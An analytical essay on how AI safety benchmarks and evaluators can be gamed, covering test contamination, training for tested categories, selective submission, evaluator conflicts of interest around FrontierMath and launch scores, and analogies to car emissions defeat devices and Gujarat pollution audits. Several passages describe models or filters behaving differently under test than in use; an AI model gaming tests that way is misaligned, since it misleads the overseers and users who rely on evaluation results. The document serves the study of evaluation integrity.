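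For tests of refusal, the obvious way to detect optimising for the score would be to compare a chatbot's results on practice and hidden prompts. AILuminate has 12,000 of each. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 0.5% of the practice prompts and 1% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.11 percentage points, so this gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the developer had seen only the 1,200 openly published prompts, the standard error would be 0.22 points and the evidence much weaker. MLCommons could run this comparison, but developers can't, because they see only their final grades.

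Emmerson and colleagues found little sign that models had memorised published safety items, but their reworded items stay within the published hazard categories, so the result is little evidence about whether developers aimed training at those categories. Testing for such training would require comparable hazards that developers didn't expect, and scores from before and after the safety training.

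### Telling gaming from improvement

Each of the four routes calls for a different check, and a check that exposes one can miss another entirely.

| How the score rose | A check that should reveal it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers in the training data | New items of the same kind | Repeating the old items |
| Training for the type of question | A new format or untested categories | New items in the old format |
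| Keeping the best of many results | Retesting the chosen version | A larger sample of versions |
| Submitting a different version | Testing the released version | Retesting the submitted version |

New questions need a comparison group because they may be harder. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% on a published test to 75% on new questions, while older models that can't have seen either set fall from 60% to 52%. About 8 of the 15 points then probably reflect harder questions, and only the other 7 suggest contamination. The best initial score on SWE-bench Pro was 23.3%, far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but that gap doesn't measure contamination because the designers of SWE-bench Pro chose longer tasks.

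Rewording an item can expose memorised text, but only if the new version still tests the same thing. Changing the format can also reveal that a model was trained for a type of question, as it did with ARC and HellaSwag. A gap in scores between formats doesn't prove gaming, though. Gringras found large format effects in safety tests without any evidence that developers had trained for one format.

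Measuring behaviour in categories the test leaves out is the most direct check on whether safety work carries over. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests about weapons, which the test covers, and it also becomes more careful about fraud, which the test doesn't cover, the improvement is probably general. If only the tested categories improve, the developer may have gamed the test or made a real but narrow improvement. New, varied requests within the tested categories can distinguish the two.

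Giving every model the same preparation, the remedy Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose, is less useful for safety. It would show how safe each model could become after the same training, but a buyer wants to know how safe the product is now. It would also require access to the models' training, which closed-model developers rarely give outsiders.

Failure rates in production traffic cover all four routes, provided that the grader recognises the failure and users' requests stay similar. A developer who halves a test's failure rate should see fewer such failures in real conversations with the released version. If the real rate doesn't change, something is wrong with the test, the training or the comparison. This evidence is available only after release, and for most products only the developer can collect it.

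### European car tests

Car regulators in Europe have a much longer record of manufacturers designing products around a fixed test. Until 2017, new car models were tested on the same laboratory driving cycle, which lasted about 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from real driving. For new cars, real emissions were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and about 39% above it in 2017.

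Much of this growing gap came from legal tuning. Manufacturers could test at a favourable temperature, start with a fully charged battery and design engines to be most efficient at the gentle speeds of the test cycle. Training a model for a known type of question is similar. It follows the rules and may improve the product somewhat, but it improves the official result more.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the laboratory test and fully switched on the nitrogen oxide controls only during the test. American regulators made the deception public in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A chatbot filter that blocks only benchmark prompts would be a close equivalent. The gap between carbon dioxide emissions in the laboratory and on the road, however, grew large through tuning that was mostly legal, so an AI test could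 also become misleading without comparable fraud.

In 2017, the EU began replacing the old test cycle with a longer, more demanding one and added road tests that measure nitrogen oxides and particles with portable instruments. Newer diesel cars emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than their predecessors. European Commission data from fuel meters show that real carbon dioxide emissions from petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 were about 20% above the new official figures.

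Much of the drop in the gap from 39% to 20% comes from the new test. If the new cycle gives a figure about 20% higher for the same car, a gap of 39% under the old cycle falls to about 16% under the new one (1.39/1.20 ≈ 1.16), even though the car has not changed. The gap also began to grow again: in German data, the International Council on Clean Transportation found that it rose from about 8% for 2018 cars to 14% for 2022 cars. In the Commission's data, plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because people drove on electricity much less than the test assumed. A safety benchmark that weights different kinds of requests wrongly has the same fault.

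The comparison with AI fails in several ways. An instrument on an exhaust pipe measures the pollutant itself, but no instrument measures the harm that follows from a chatbot's reply. Some users work hard to get dangerous answers, whereas drivers don't usually try to make their cars pollute more. A car's engine also stays much the same after approval, while a developer can change a model or its filters within days.

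Tuning is also harder to distinguish from cheating in AI systems than in cars. Engineers had to write the code for Volkswagen's defeat device, and investigators could look for it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that a model can learn to behave differently under test from training pressure alone, in which case there may be no such code to find and nobody who intended the behaviour.

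## Evidence on the incentives of evaluators

European regulators write the test that car makers have to pass, but in AI, a developer may pay for a test, own its questions or grade its own model. Independent evaluators also need funding, access to unreleased models and results that people will read. A test can bring them all three even if it doesn't track harm very well.

### How an evaluator can favour the proxy

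Suppose a safety leaderboard has room for one more test. In this invented example, leading models refuse 99.8% to 99.9% of requests for help with nerve agents and 60% to 95% of requests for insulting jokes. An evaluator who wants attention will choose the joke test because it ranks the models clearly and makes a better headline, even though a failure on nerve agents could do far more harm.

The choice of thresholds gives evaluators similar discretion. If AILuminate's upper limit for a grade of Good were twice the reference rate instead of 1.5 times, a chatbot with 200 violating replies, against 120 for the reference, would move from Fair to Good. An evaluator with a long series of results also has a reason to keep an outdated test, because a new one breaks the comparison with earlier models. Organisations can still give up a familiar test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

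Truong and colleagues' evaluation game leaves such motives out, because its evaluator wants what society wants. Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation: Subjects, Evaluators, and Society*, drop that assumption. In their model, society wants to find subjects with some property but can't check for it, so it delegates the job to an evaluator, who designs a test. The model then sorts every possible state of a subject by four sets:

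- *I<sub>s</sub>*: states with the property that society cares about
- *I<sub>e</sub>*: states that the evaluator would like to find
- *P*: states that pass the test
- *R*: states that the subject can reach with the effort it has available

A good test passes a reachable state if, and only if, that state serves society:

$$R \cap P = R \cap I_s$$

A mismatch between *P* and *I<sub>e</sub>* is usually an error, since an evaluator who controls the test would correct it if they noticed it. A mismatch between *I<sub>e</sub>* and *I<sub>s</sub>* is harder to correct because the evaluator benefits from it. For example, a company that sells safety tests to developers may want repeat customers. If it sets a lenient threshold, a mediocre chatbot passes, and neither the company nor the developer has a reason to complain.

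Laufer and colleagues give the example of grade inflation. In a study of 200 US colleges and universities, the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, instructors who give them get better reviews, and universities may get more donations from satisfied graduates. Another example is the 2021 Tokyo Olympics, where organisers paid for a springy running track that made records more likely. A benchmark's organisers could similarly raise scores by supplying an especially helpful scaffold.

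The model classifies conflicts but doesn't predict how common they are. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) predicts that developers gain more from influencing a benchmark's design as the stakes rise. In the four-context example, a developer has worked on only two contexts, and its product gives 4 harmful replies per thousand in those and 12 in the others. A test that weights all four equally gives a result of 8 per thousand. The developer could lower this to 6 without changing the product by persuading the evaluator to put three-quarters of the weight on the two contexts it has worked on.

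Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that collects fees from the developers it tests. One simulated developer gained market share while spending slightly less on safety, but the researchers ran this comparison only twice, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Five benchmark developers on their own tests

A test can also go out of date because nobody has a reason to maintain it. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia.

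The participants wanted safety benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used the ones they had made. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any developer had adopted it. The participants in industry based their own safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) instead of published benchmarks. One participant thought safety benchmarks were often part of a company's publicity, and another worried that they give developers a false sense of safety.

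Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He considered a prompt valid only until he shared it, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They lacked the time, the money or new data, and one had dropped his plans because he never heard whether anyone was using the benchmark.

Three participants described saturation, where all models score very well, as a common reason for retiring a benchmark. This makes sense for a test meant to rank models. But a safety test that every current model passes is still worth keeping, because a later model could fail it.

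Five interviews can show that these motives exist and suggest why benchmarks become outdated, but not how common any of this is. Even if the five were a random sample, finding one who updates their work would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to about 72% of benchmark developers doing so. The sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. Interviewees may also want to appear competent, though that would make them more likely to overstate than understate how well they maintain their benchmarks.

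### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a well-documented conflict of interest. Epoch didn't disclose the funding when it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch didn't mention in that line that OpenAI had access to the problems.

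In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch had told them to keep the problems secret and not even discuss them by email. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

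Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but couldn't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had asked to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

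None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on withheld problems. Besiroglu's reply had described this withheld set as if it already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. Several commenters pointed out that a developer who promises not to train on the problems can still run many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score.

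In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the withheld set wouldn't be new to OpenAI, since the company would still receive the problems and could, for instance, pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch later withheld some of the problems themselves in Tier 4, the hardest tier. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to only 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. It had access to all 290 problems in the easier tiers, but to the solutions for only 237.

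As with AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts, comparing the two groups of problems is a check for contamination. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro were:

| Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two gaps are in opposite directions, and Epoch AI reports that neither is statistically significant. But the check could miss a sizeable advantage, because with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points.

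Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It also reports there that it fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, which is some evidence of good faith because the admission is embarrassing for a benchmark maker. Epoch took a grant from Schmidt Sciences for a later set of unsolved problems, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. It sells access to the programs that check the answers, but promises to offer all buyers the same terms and give none exclusive access. Developers can still become paying customers, but none controls the test.

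A testing company may sell other services to the developers whose models it tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. If a company sells a developer training data and also tests the resulting model, it has a reason to build tests that suit that data. This incentive is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't prove that any ranking was biased.

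### Developers who mark their own models

A developer who runs the test and publishes the result doesn't need to influence anyone else. The Fortune journalist Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Several scores changed after OpenAI first published it on 3 September, and some changed back by the following evening:

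| Result | First version | Republished version | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, scaffold and run, and that its fixes reflected its best estimates. On FrontierMath, a few problems account for large changes in score. The three scores for Fable 5.1 are consistent with 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems.

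The changes don't show that OpenAI set out to make Astra look better. Some of them helped rivals, for example by raising two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark. An engineer at another company also told Forlini that late changes before a launch are common. But readers couldn't check the hallucination rate in any version, and two Stanford researchers noted that OpenAI's safety report didn't give the number of test items.

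Self-grading becomes harder to check when the grader is the developer's own model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had rated the work. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a high figure may both impress investors and alarm regulators, and a model may rate work by a similar model too high or too low. Outside researchers could test for bias by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

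### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike these cases, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how results differ when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it for two years with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Normally, an industrial plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would usually have cost, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

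The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of 233, a number given by the research funder 3ie, it changed four things:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20% chance of a check.
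4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

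The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The audit reports alone would not have shown the change reliably, since more honest readings raise reported pollution while cleaner plants lower it.

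The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Other data suggest that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other industries, but they cite a similar pattern among credit-rating agencies. Other researchers compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

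### Independent audits of AI developers

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer grants access, so even an evaluator who takes no money has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. It doesn't count a company's internal audit team as independent. These rules would expose some conflicts and prevent others, but an AI company could still choose and pay its auditor.

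An Illinois measure calls for annual independent audits from 2028, and California lawmakers have considered a registry of AI auditors. Gujarat already had annual audits and certified auditors when its audits produced so many false readings. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but qualified ones would still have a reason to please their clients. To resemble Gujarat's reformed system, an audit law would need to have someone other than the developer assign the auditor and set the fee, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

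Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements on one-day visits, while tests for dangerous biological or hacking abilities need specialists and months of preparation. If only three organisations can do the work and two of them already depend on the developer for income, drawing one at random does little to make the auditor independent.

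In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. With enough access, these evaluators could see data that outsiders usually can't, such as failure rates in production traffic and the scores of discarded versions. But a voluntary commitment doesn't stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator. Working closely with a client may also affect an evaluator's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, though Gujarat's auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed.

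The right to publish matters as much as access. Epoch could publish any model's FrontierMath score, but for a time it couldn't say who had paid for the benchmark. An embedded evaluator would need the right to publish unfavourable results and the terms of the arrangement, preferably guaranteed by a contract signed before the first test.

Repeating some of the tests, as in Gujarat, would catch an evaluator who reported a false score, but it would not show that a test leaves out most of the harm.
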